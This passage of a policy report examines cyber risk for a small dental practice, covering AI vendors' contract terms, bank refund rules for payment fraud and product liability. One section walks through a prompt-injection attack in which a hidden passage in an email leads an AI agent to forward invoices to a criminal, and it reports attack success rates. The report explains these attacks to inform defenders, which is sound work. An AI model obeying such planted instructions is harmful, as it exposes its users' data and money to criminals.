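Automatic updates are the most direct remedy. If they cut installation from 43 days to one, each row in the table would gain 42 days, and the practice manager would not have to remember to install anything. They work best for browsers and operating systems, provided they are on by default. Clinics have some reason to hesitate to update medical equipment automatically, because an update can stop an X-ray program from working during appointments.

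Automatic updates don't help when the software's maker has stopped issuing fixes. They also wouldn't have protected Firefox users in Epoch's experiment, because Mozilla had published the code for the fixes but hadn't yet released them as an update. Only Mozilla could have shortened that delay.

Surnow proposes scanning as a service for small and foreign firms. The AI company or a trusted third party would look for weaknesses in a customer's network without giving the customer the model. Anthropic moved in this direction when it announced, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that security companies would build Mythos into their products, so that users receive an alert or a suggested fix but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's approval route for managed services lets an IT firm do similar work by hand.

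A scan might well find the dental practice's open firewall page or an update its contractor missed, but organizations often don't act on the results. Among the suppliers to other organizations that Verizon examined, only 23% had fully corrected missing or badly protected multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the findings on weak passwords and faulty permissions took almost eight months. A dental practice would probably do no better with its own list of flaws, so the service would need to include repairs. The scanning company would also need access to many clients' networks, which would make it as valuable a target as a managed service provider.

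Subsidies have so far gone mostly to large partners and open-source projects. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source repair. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Spending the money on shared software makes sense because one repair to a widely used library can protect every business that installs it, while the $35 million divided among the roughly 1.4 million British businesses with employees would come to $25 each.

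But credits pay for the use of a model, and there are too few people to check the findings and write fixes. The credits also don't reach suppliers like the one that makes the practice's records software, which is neither open source nor important enough for Glasswing. None of these funds is designed to pay for a scan of that program and a programmer to fix the flaws it finds, though this could protect a few thousand practices at once.

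## What AI vendors' terms and settings leave to small customers

The dental practice takes on a different risk when it starts using AI itself. Suppose it connects its mailbox to an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, so that the agent can reply to patients, book appointments and sort invoices. This makes the practice a deployer, and its contract with the AI vendor determines who has to supervise the agent and who pays if it causes harm. A practice of twelve people usually accepts that contract by clicking a button.

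### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The table below compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's terms for businesses, which consist of a general agreement and the *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13. OpenAI's entries on quality and damages come from the May 2025 version of the general agreement. A newer version, dated January 1, 2026, keeps the 12-month limit on damages, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

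| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | "As is", with no promise that answers are accurate | Works largely as its documentation describes, otherwise "as is" |
| Most the vendor will pay | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, except after gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Not covered | Not covered, with exceptions that include a breach of OpenAI's own security commitments |
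| Lawsuits by third parties | Covers intellectual property claims only | Covers intellectual property claims only |
| Checking answers | Customer decides when a person should review them | Customer judges whether they are accurate and suitable |
| What an agent does | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is responsible for the agent's actions, messages and purchases |

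Anthropic also promises not to train its models on business customers' content, and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer agrees. OpenAI has independent auditors examine its security and will send a customer the auditors' reports once a year on request. These promises protect data the vendor holds but don't cover what an agent does inside the practice's mailbox.

If a medical practice pays $300 a month for an AI agent and a fault on the vendor's side lets a criminal copy its patient records, the practice could usually recover no more than a year's fees from the vendor, or $3,600. That is less than a tenth of the $38,000 median insurance claim from small American firms. A hospital group that spends $3 million a year could recover up to $3 million. Whether a court would enforce the limit depends partly on the law on defective products.

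The limit may never apply, because neither vendor promises in these terms that its agent will resist deception. A practice whose agent followed instructions in a criminal's email would first have to show that the vendor had broken some other promise or a legal duty.

The practice could even owe the vendor money. Anthropic's terms require the customer to indemnify it, meaning cover its legal costs and damages, against third-party claims that arise from use in violation of its usage policy. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this indemnity. If a criminal took control of the practice's agent and used it to defraud patients, a patient might sue Anthropic, and Anthropic might require the practice to cover its costs. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that Anthropic itself broke the law or the agreement, and it is debatable whether a hijacked agent's behavior counts as the customer's use,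 but a small customer would have to pay a lawyer to argue either point.

Cheaper plans can come with less protection. OpenAI's service terms indemnify customers on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans against claims about the model's output, but don't mention the Business plan, which a twelve-person practice would more likely buy. Administrators' access to logs of how staff use the service is also mentioned for those three plans but not for Business. If the Business plan has no equivalent, the practice would find it harder to work out what went wrong.

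Some practices won't have a business contract. A manager who uses a personal Claude subscription at work is covered by Anthropic's consumer terms, which also apply to its agents Claude Code and Cowork on individual plans. Those terms make the user responsible for "all Actions".

### Whether large customers get better terms

Companies seldom publish their negotiated contracts, but the US government's are public. OpenAI's agreement for federal customers, which the government approved on April 30, 2026, differs in several ways from the standard May 2025 version.

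| | Standard customer | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity owed to OpenAI | Yes | None |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration | Federal procedure for contract disputes |
| When OpenAI may suspend the service | Legal requirement, security emergency, or any violation of the agreement or policies | Legal requirement or security emergency |
| Time to cancel if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures | Five business days from the change | Five business days from learning of the change |
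| Limit on damages | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments, with added exceptions such as fraud |

The deadline for canceling matters to a small organization because a practice manager on a week's holiday could miss the whole period. The government's period starts only once the government knows about the change.

Federal contracting rules explain some of these differences, so a private company of similar size might not get them. Anthropic has also reworded its terms for federal customers. But under OpenAI's federal agreement, an individual order form overrides the standard text, so a buyer with lawyers could put special conditions there. Even the US government kept the 12-month limit, so the dental practice is unlikely to get it removed.

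### How an email can give an agent orders

Using an agent also gives criminals a new way to attack the practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something the user didn't ask for. At the dental practice, it might happen like this:

1. The manager asks the agent to go through the morning's emails and deal with routine ones.
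2. A criminal has sent an email that looks like a patient's question but also contains a passage meant for the agent, perhaps in text that a person can't see.
3. The agent loads the email. The model now has the manager's request and the criminal's passage in front of it, both as text.
4. The model mistakes the passage for a legitimate order and, for example, looks for recent invoices.
5. The agent uses its access to the mailbox to forward them to the criminal, who can now write a convincing false invoice.

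No one at the practice has clicked on anything or given away a password. The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only draft replies, the manager may notice something odd before sending one, but if it can send emails and make payments, the criminal may succeed before anyone looks.

Ordinary software can separate commands from data, but a language model has to interpret both. OpenAI finds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would miss a message that gives the agent a plausible reason to forward an invoice.

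In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The company also called firm guarantees "challenging", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### How far vendors have reduced the risk

Results from 2026 are much better, though they come from different tests.

| Test of Anthropic's models | Attacks that succeeded |
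|---|---|
| Agent operating a computer screen, February 2026, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Browser agent, Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | About 31% before safeguards |
| Browser agent, Claude Opus 5, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5 |

The February figures come from VentureBeat, another technology news site, and the May figure from a later VentureBeat article. The Decoder reported the rest. The Gray Swan results are the best evidence of progress because they compare two models on the same test. The fall from 57.1% to 2.0% doesn't establish a trend, because the agents, the attacks and the number of attempts all differed.

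Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks criminals will use. They aren't a random sample, because criminals will look for attacks that the testers didn't include.

A remaining 2% could also be unevenly spread. Thousands of customers may run the same model with similar settings, so a passage that deceives one agent could deceive most of them until the vendor responds, whereas a scam that fools one practice manager may fail with the next. This uniformity also helps defenders, because one improvement to the model protects every customer who uses it.

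Customers have had trouble comparing vendors' resistance to prompt injection because vendors publish different kinds of results, or none. In VentureBeat's spring 2026 comparison, Anthropic had published results for four kinds of agent use and for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

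According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of accounts where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions instead of telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed.

This advice is sensible but makes the agent much less useful. An agent that isn't logged in to the practice's mailbox can't answer its email. If the manager has to approve 40 actions a day, the agent saves less time, and the manager will probably start approving requests without reading them. Relying on a busy person to phone every supplier whose bank details change has the same weakness.

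### The OpenClaw installations of early 2026

An agent's settings can also make it dangerous. OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp. It can work with email, calendars and files, using a language model the user chooses. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, described it as a hobby project and warned that "most non-techies should not install this."

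The number of OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach from the internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in the last week of January 2026, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214. The count had passed 135,000 by February 12, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites about 500,000 in late March. Some of the growth may reflect better searching, because researchers used different methods.

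The security company Bitsight detected more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations, and Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how users probably came to open them to outside connections. During setup, users chose where OpenClaw would accept connections from. The local option limited access to the same computer, but many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server and chose a setting that accepted outside connections.

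OpenClaw then blocked the control page. The error message recommended a safer connection but also included the setting for turning the check off. Some users turned the check off, and others placed a relay program in front of OpenClaw that made every visitor appear to be using the same computer. This could remove the login requirement. Otherwise, OpenClaw required outside visitors to enter a password or access code, but either could be a single letter.

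Researchers disagreed about how much of this exposure users had caused. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, while Censys found that it accepted only local ones. Both may have been right, but about different installation methods. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation states that a regular installation accepts only local connections by default, while container images, which are ready-made packages, accept outside ones. A user who installed a container image could therefore have exposed the assistant without changing any settings.

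The developers fixed some of these problems quickly. They removed the option to run OpenClaw without a login when they gave the project its current name in late January. They also repaired a serious flaw that affected even local installations. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a malicious webpage could use the owner's browser to get the assistant's access code and take control of the assistant. Even owners who had chosen the safest connection setting therefore had to install the update.

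An unofficial review, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), reports that 78% of the installations SecurityScorecard found still carried one of the project's two earlier names, which means they predated the version that removed the no-login option.

Most of the exposed installations Censys found still required an access code, so exposure doesn't necessarily mean compromise. Estimates of the share that were vulnerable range from 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* to 63% in Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same company's research. It isn't known how many belonged to small organizations. Cruz found some in healthcare, finance and government, but the largest group was in technology, which includes companies that rent cheap servers to people experimenting.

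Leaving OpenClaw's control page open to the internet with a weak password is a mistake similar to the one behind the 600 FortiGate break-ins. Here, the intruder would also get an assistant that already had access to the practice's email. The company providing the model would not see the open page directly, only the requests that reached its model. If the practice had connected OpenClaw to Claude through a commercial account, it would also owe Anthropic the fees for whatever the intruder asked the model to do.

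Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports from OpenClaw's code repository that described security concerns. The concerns clustered around failures to control access, exposure of sensitive data and unsafe execution of commands. The researchers didn't check whether attackers could exploit each one. They also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit commenters and sorted them into seven groups:

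- give the agent as little access as possible
- isolate it from other systems
- monitor it
- vet add-ons
- protect passwords
- require human approval
- restrict network connections

A security team would consider the tasks on this list routine, but the dental practice would have to ask its IT contractor to do nearly all of them, probably for an extra fee.

### How many businesses manage these risks

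DSIT found that 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it in late 2025. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks. The share among charities was similar, at 27%.

That leaves about 330,000 businesses without such practices, and most of them must be small. Britain has only about 43,000 businesses with 50 or more employees, so even if all of those lacked such practices, at least 85% of the group would have fewer than 50 employees. As with the victim counts, this large share doesn't mean that small businesses are more likely than larger ones to lack such practices.

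The 24% figure also includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to manage yet, so the share among actual users could be higher. But answers to a related question suggest that size matters. Only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, a group that includes AI vendors, compared with 30% of medium businesses and 48% of large ones.

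Businesses also rarely go to official sources for security information. 1% named the NCSC as a source, while 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider. Vendors that want small customers to use agents safely may do better to address the customers' IT contractors than the customers themselves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, but these mostly don't cover the practice's email agent. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and give information to businesses that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft or tampering. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

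Deployers' main duties apply when they use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers must design these systems to be accurate and secure. The original law set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

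An agent that answers routine email would not normally count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules would not require the practice to limit the agent's access to its mailbox, or require the vendor to make the agent resist hidden instructions.

The law gives small firms some relief. The maximum fine for breaching the deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A practice with €2 million in revenue would therefore risk at most €60,000. Small providers can also use simpler documentation. But a small deployer of a high-risk system still has to find someone competent to oversee it.

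### Which duties moved

Vendors have a good case for leaving some of this work to customers. The practice knows which emails contain patient records and whether its agent needs to send messages at all. If it lets the agent write drafts but not send them, it removes much of the danger with one decision. A vendor that imposed the same limit on everyone would make the agent useless to customers with good reasons to let it act alone.

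Providers also do security work that no customer could do. OpenAI scans for injection attempts, checks links, limits what its agents can access and pays researchers who find new attacks. It also uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do, and has described one such discovery that led to an update. Anthropic tests its browser extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques.

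Older contracts offer little evidence that vendors have shifted their own former duties onto customers. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms*, since replaced, already required customers to evaluate the model's answers, with human review where appropriate, and made them responsible for all activity under their accounts. Those terms also included the 12-month limit on damages.

| Duty | Who has it in late 2026 | What changed |
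|---|---|---|
| Checking answers and securing the account | Customer | Stayed |
| Bearing losses above a year's fees | Customer, in most cases | Stayed |
| Limiting an agent's access, reviewing its actions, watching its payments | Customer | New |
| Making models resist hidden instructions | Provider, without guaranteeing the result | New |
| Making sure OpenClaw requires a login | OpenClaw's developers, though users can still undermine it | Moved from the user |

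OpenAI's explicit rules for supervising AI agents date from September 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. They require customers to set appropriate limits, review what agents do and report payment errors to their bank. This is new work rather than work that OpenAI used to do, because a person who only asked a chatbot questions had no agent to supervise.

Supervising an AI agent burdens small customers more because, like monitoring a network, it has a fixed cost. It is also harder to hold providers to their share of the new work. If the next model were easier to deceive, a small customer would have no obvious claim under these terms as long as the service still matched its documentation.

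## Bank reimbursement for payments made under deception

The dental practice would usually turn to its bank first to recover stolen money, because an AI vendor's contract will rarely help. The bank's duty to refund depends largely on who gave the instruction. A transfer is unauthorized if a criminal logs in to the practice's account and makes it, but authorized if the practice manager makes it after being deceived by a false invoice. British banks call the deception case authorized push payment (APP) fraud. The law has traditionally left that loss with the customer.

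AI can help a criminal at each step of a false-invoice fraud. After getting into a supplier's mailbox, the criminal can have a language model read years of messages, find an invoice due next week and write in the supplier's usual style to ask for payment to a new account. If the customer's manager hesitates, the criminal can phone with a cloned voice to confirm the change. The criminal also needs an account to receive the money. A foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, describes criminals using deepfakes and invented identities to get past the checks on new accounts. The foreword, by the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, doesn't estimate how often this works.

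Calling the supplier back on the number already on file defeats the cloned voice. British banks also offer Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It should flag the false supplier unless the criminal has an account in a similar name, but the manager may ignore the warning if the criminal has already said to expect a mismatch.

The best-known thefts of this kind happened at large companies. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm with about 18,000 staff, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Small organizations seldom appear in public accounts of these thefts, perhaps because they don't have to disclose a loss of, say, £12,000.

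### How much firms lose

DSIT estimates that 3% of British businesses, or about 43,000, suffered fraud as a result of a breach or attack within a year. They suffered about 130,000 frauds, an average of three each. The median cost was £110, but the worst-hit tenth, about 4,300 businesses, each lost £12,000 or more, and therefore at least £50 million in total.

Figures from banks' own records are of a similar order of magnitude. According to UK Finance (2026), APP fraud cost British victims £576.4 million in 2025, including £75.6 million lost by businesses of all sizes. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) reports that invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal diverts a genuine payment, cost businesses and other holders of non-personal accounts £28 million. That was 13% less than the year before.

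This is some evidence against the view that AI is already driving up invoice fraud, because invoice fraud is one of the crimes that a good writing tool should help most. Better checks by banks may have hidden the effect, and the strongest models came out later. APP losses of all kinds did rise by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). But 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which people typically pay for goods that never arrive.

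Losses in insurance claims are much larger. Coalition (2026), an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reports an average loss of $141,000 from payment fraud in 2025 and $27,000 from business email compromise. Payment fraud claims fell 18% in frequency that year. These averages have the same gaps as other insurance data.

Coalition also recovered $21.8 million of stolen money, but in only about 108 cases, at an average of $202,000 each. The average recovery is larger than the average loss, either because recoveries come mostly from big thefts or because Coalition subtracts recovered money before calculating the average loss. In both cases, a small firm shouldn't count on getting its money back this way.

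Training staff to spot false invoices wouldn't have stopped all of these thefts. In 20% of them, the criminal sent instructions straight to the bank, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), so no employee had a chance to notice. In 39% of the thefts, Coalition found no confirmed break-in to an email account.

### Who gets a refund in Britain

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund many victims of APP fraud. A claim works roughly like this:

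1. The victim reports the fraud to the bank that sent the money, within 13 months of the payment.
2. The bank checks that the rule covers the victim and the payment. It covers individuals, micro-enterprises, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. The money must have gone from one British account to another through Faster Payments, the usual system for bank transfers, or CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments.
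3. The bank checks for exceptions. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning or failing to report the fraud promptly, unless the customer was vulnerable. It can also refuse a false claim or an ordinary dispute with a seller.
4. The bank refunds up to £85,000, and may keep back an excess of up to £100. It normally has five business days to do this, or up to 35 if it needs more information.
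5. The firm that received the stolen money pays half of the refund.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) originally set the maximum reimbursement at £415,000. Small payment firms had warned that a few large claims could bankrupt them. The regulator cut the maximum to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect and said this would still cover over 99% of claims, according to FF News.

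The equal split changed more for the firm that holds the criminal's account than for the victim's bank. The firm holding the account can see whether money leaves minutes after arriving, but it previously had little to lose if the account belonged to a criminal. The victim's bank already had some reason to act, because several large banks had voluntarily agreed to refund their own customers.

### A £60,000 payment for a scanner

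Suppose the dental practice is in Britain and pays £60,000 for a new X-ray scanner into a criminal's account. With twelve people, the practice is too big to count as a micro-enterprise, which has fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover of no more than €2 million, according to The Payments Association's *Businesses remain vulnerable to APP fraud despite mandatory reimbursement rules*.

| Victim of the £60,000 fraud | Refund guaranteed by the rule |
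|---|---|
| Dental practice with 8 staff and turnover under €2 million | At least £59,900 |
| Dental practice with 12 staff | None |
| Building firm with 15 staff | None |
| Charity with 15 staff and an income of £900,000 | At least £59,900 |

In the first and last cases, the two payment firms would each pay about £30,000. The charity qualifies despite having 15 staff because charities are judged only on income. The practice might still be able to argue that it qualifies if several of its staff work part-time, because the EU definition on which the British one is based counts part-timers as fractions of an employee.

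The 15-person building firm would have to rely on its bank's goodwill, a quick recall of the money, or a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms for free. The service accepts complaints from many businesses with fewer than 50 employees and decides what is fair in each case. A lawsuit would be harder because Britain's Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank must ordinarily carry out a payment its customer has clearly authorized, even if a criminal deceived the customer.

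The rule covers most British businesses, because most have fewer than ten employees. The limit still seems hard to justify. A firm loses protection worth up to £85,000 per fraud when it hires its tenth employee, but that hire doesn't give it a finance department. One respondent to the regulator's consultation asked it to cover all small and medium-sized firms (Payment Systems Regulator, 2023).

Extending the rule wouldn't be very expensive. Payment firms refunded £249.6 million under it in the year to March 2026. Refunding all of the £75.6 million that businesses lost in 2025 would have added at most about 30%, and less in practice, because that sum includes losses by large companies, losses above the limit, and losses by micro-enterprises that already qualify. The argument against extension is that a business can set its own rules for approving payments, and might relax them if the bank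 bore the loss.

### What the refunds have changed

Payment firms returned 88% of the money lost in reimbursable cases between October 2024 and March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That figure excludes claims the firms judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, used a broader count of APP fraud and found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Both figures combine individuals with micro-enterprises and charities, so they don't show what share of their losses small businesses recovered.

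How much a victim gets back also depends on their bank. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though some of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims under an exception for customers who hadn't been careful enough, while others never used it.

It is less clear whether the rule reduced fraud. Frontier estimates that the annual value of scams fell by £73 million, or 21%, from its 2023 level. UK Finance (2026) objects that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025.

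The two counts use different dates. Frontier assigns each scam to the month the victim paid and includes only those reported within six months, so it misses many investment scams. UK Finance assigns each one to the date the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 figure includes payments made before the rule took effect. It also includes international payments and larger businesses, which the rule doesn't cover.

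Old scams are a less convincing explanation for the rise in early 2026, because the number of cases grew by 25% and most were purchase scams, which victims tend to discover quickly. Frontier had already found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams. The rule may therefore have done more to prevent large frauds than small ones.

The rule started for every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. Its best evidence is that the firms that stood to lose the most money improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. This fits the idea that sharing the cost made firms check their own account holders more carefully. Part of the difference could have arisen without the rule, because firms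 often do better after an unusually bad year.

Some criminals probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. That estimate changes to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain if Frontier attributes both the whole international increase and a likely fall in slowly reported scams to the rule.

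### Carelessness, delays and small banks

Frontier found no sign that guaranteed refunds had made customers less cautious, which critics had warned would happen. Firms refused only 3% of claims for lack of care, but they told Frontier that this exception was hard to use even when they doubted the customer's care, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence that customers were careful. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and it couldn't have made the rest careless. Behavior may change as more people learn about it.

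Some payments have become slower because firms now question or hold more of them, mainly transfers to crypto exchanges or abroad and those involving suspected criminal accounts. Before the rule began, the regulator expected delays and extra checks to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier didn't estimate this cost, but it found that use of Faster Payments had kept growing.

The cost to small payment firms is the most serious of these objections. Across the industry, total refunds stayed about the same because fraud fell as the refund rate rose. Prevention and paperwork, however, added £44 million to £56 million a year in costs. For most firms in Frontier's sample, the cost of refunds either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one firm it rose by 2.6% of revenue. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that firms have left the market, though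 one year of data may be too little to show whether they will. If some small payment firms eventually close or turn away risky customers, small businesses could have fewer places to bank.

The rule may change in 2027. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to open a consultation in December 2026 and announce its decisions in May 2027. The planned topics include slow claims, investment scams and clearer guidance on the care expected of customers, but not the size limit for businesses.

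### Two American firms and their banks

In the United States, the dental practice would have no comparable right to a refund, whatever its size. Federal rules on electronic transfers protect consumers' accounts, while most business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If an employee sends money because of a false invoice, the payment counts as authorized, so the business normally bears the loss. Article 4A also lets the receiving bank credit a payment by account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

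A business is more likely to get its money back if the criminal gave the bank the payment instruction. The bank must then refund the payment unless it followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure that the customer had agreed to. In judging whether a procedure meets this standard, courts consider the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks do. Courts applying the standard reached opposite results in two cases involving small firms.

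In May 2009, criminals used the login details of Patco, a family-owned construction company in Maine, to send $588,851 out of its account over several days. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, leaving a loss of about $345,000. The bank's software had given the transfers very high risk scores, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or called Patco. The bank had also begun asking security questions for every payment over $1, which gave any spying software on Patco's computers frequent chances to record the answers. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure, taken as a whole, was not commercially reasonable. The bank later settled and repaid the loss.

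Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010, when criminals used an employee's login to send it to Cyprus. Its bank had offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and a second approves it. Choice had declined in writing, and argued that it sometimes had only one of the two employees in the office. When Choice had asked whether the bank could block foreign transfers, the bank said it couldn't block only those and recommended dual control again. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another federal appeals court decided for the bank.

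The cases came out differently mainly because Patco's bank had a warning and didn't act on it, while Choice had turned down its bank's offer of a protection that would probably have stopped the theft.

That distinction is reasonable but hard on the smallest organizations. A hospital chain can use dual control with little effort, but a practice with one manager has to involve a dentist between patients or delay the payment. If the practice signs a form refusing dual control, who bears a later loss may depend on that form. An American practice should read its bank's security options at least as carefully as its insurance policy.

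These rulings matter for thefts in which criminals go directly to the bank, as they did in a fifth of Coalition's cases. Neither ruling would help a practice whose manager made the payment.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, applies to more companies and protects larger businesses than the British rule. It requires companies in the sectors the government selects to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government planned to start with banks, telecom companies and some digital platforms. The framework protects businesses with fewer than 100 employees and turnover below a set limit, so both the dental practice and the 15-person building firm could qualify.

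Under the Australian law, a victim gets compensation only if a company failed in its duties, and the cost can then be divided among several companies. A small firm may struggle to show what its bank or phone company should have noticed, though it can complain to an ombudsman instead of going to court. Companies that break the rules risk fines of more than A$50 million. The duties apply to a sector only after the government has formally selected it, and in late 2025 the government was still consulting on the selection and the detailed codes.

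The Payments Association (2026) cites official European figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent credit transfers. The European Union has so far put more weight on checking payees' names. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check, free of charge, whether the payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer in euros. Businesses get this check too. A bank that fails to carry it out may have to refund the resulting loss.

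In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will apply only after a long transition. It would require refunds when a criminal poses as the victim's own bank. This would do little for the practice, because the European Commission designed the right for consumers and it doesn't cover criminals posing as suppliers. Online platforms that learned of fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay banks for some refunds. Britain is reviewing its own payments law, and Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) describes the Treasury's proposals as quite different from the EU's.

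| Place | What a 12-person practice gets after paying a false invoice |
|---|---|
| Britain | No guaranteed refund; a possible complaint to the ombudsman |
| United States | Usually nothing from the bank |
| Australia | Compensation if a regulated company failed in its duties, once those duties apply |
| European Union | A refund if the bank failed to check the payee's name, but not for the deception itself |

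### Companies outside the refund rule

British banks complain that they alone pay for frauds that start elsewhere. According to Business Quarter, 58% of APP fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecom networks. Platforms and telecom networks each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants both industries to contribute money and marketplaces to verify sellers. It has an interest in this because it represents the companies that currently pay, but Frontier also heard in interviews that the rule targets only one part of the problem.

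Pressure on platforms is growing in other ways. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Stricter rules for advertisements and marketplaces would help people who buy goods or investments online, but they would do much less for the dental practice, because false invoices usually arrive by email.

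Telecom companies could do more about scams that use cloned voices, because they carry the calls and can sometimes tell that the caller's number is fake. British mobile networks already send some banks real-time signals of a possible scam, so a bank could hold a payment while the customer is still on the phone.

The British rule gives AI companies no financial reason to act. A company whose model was used to write the false invoice or copy the supplier's voice owes nothing toward the refund, and the two banks that share the cost cannot find out which model was used. The regulator plans to publish data on the platforms and services criminals use to reach victims, but that data won't identify the AI tool they used. Even if a bank knew which model was used, it would need some other law to recover its money from the company.

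## Product liability and the small business as claimant

If the police never find the criminal who broke into the dental practice, the practice can recover its losses only from someone else, possibly the maker of a product that failed. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, often even if nobody was careless. The EU will extend this law to software and AI in December 2026, but the practice will gain little, because the new rules compensate people rather than businesses.

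The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, sets the rules for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A firewall sold before then stays under the old law. Each EU country has to pass its own version, and many are late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three countries that had finished and twelve with drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. Until a country passes its law, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company.

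### A patient's claim against the firewall maker

The practice's patients stand to gain more from product liability law than the practice does. Suppose a criminal exploits a flaw in the firewall and locks the practice's records. A dentist who can't look up a patient's allergies prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient could sue the firewall's maker, but would have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

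The damage is easy to show. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages.

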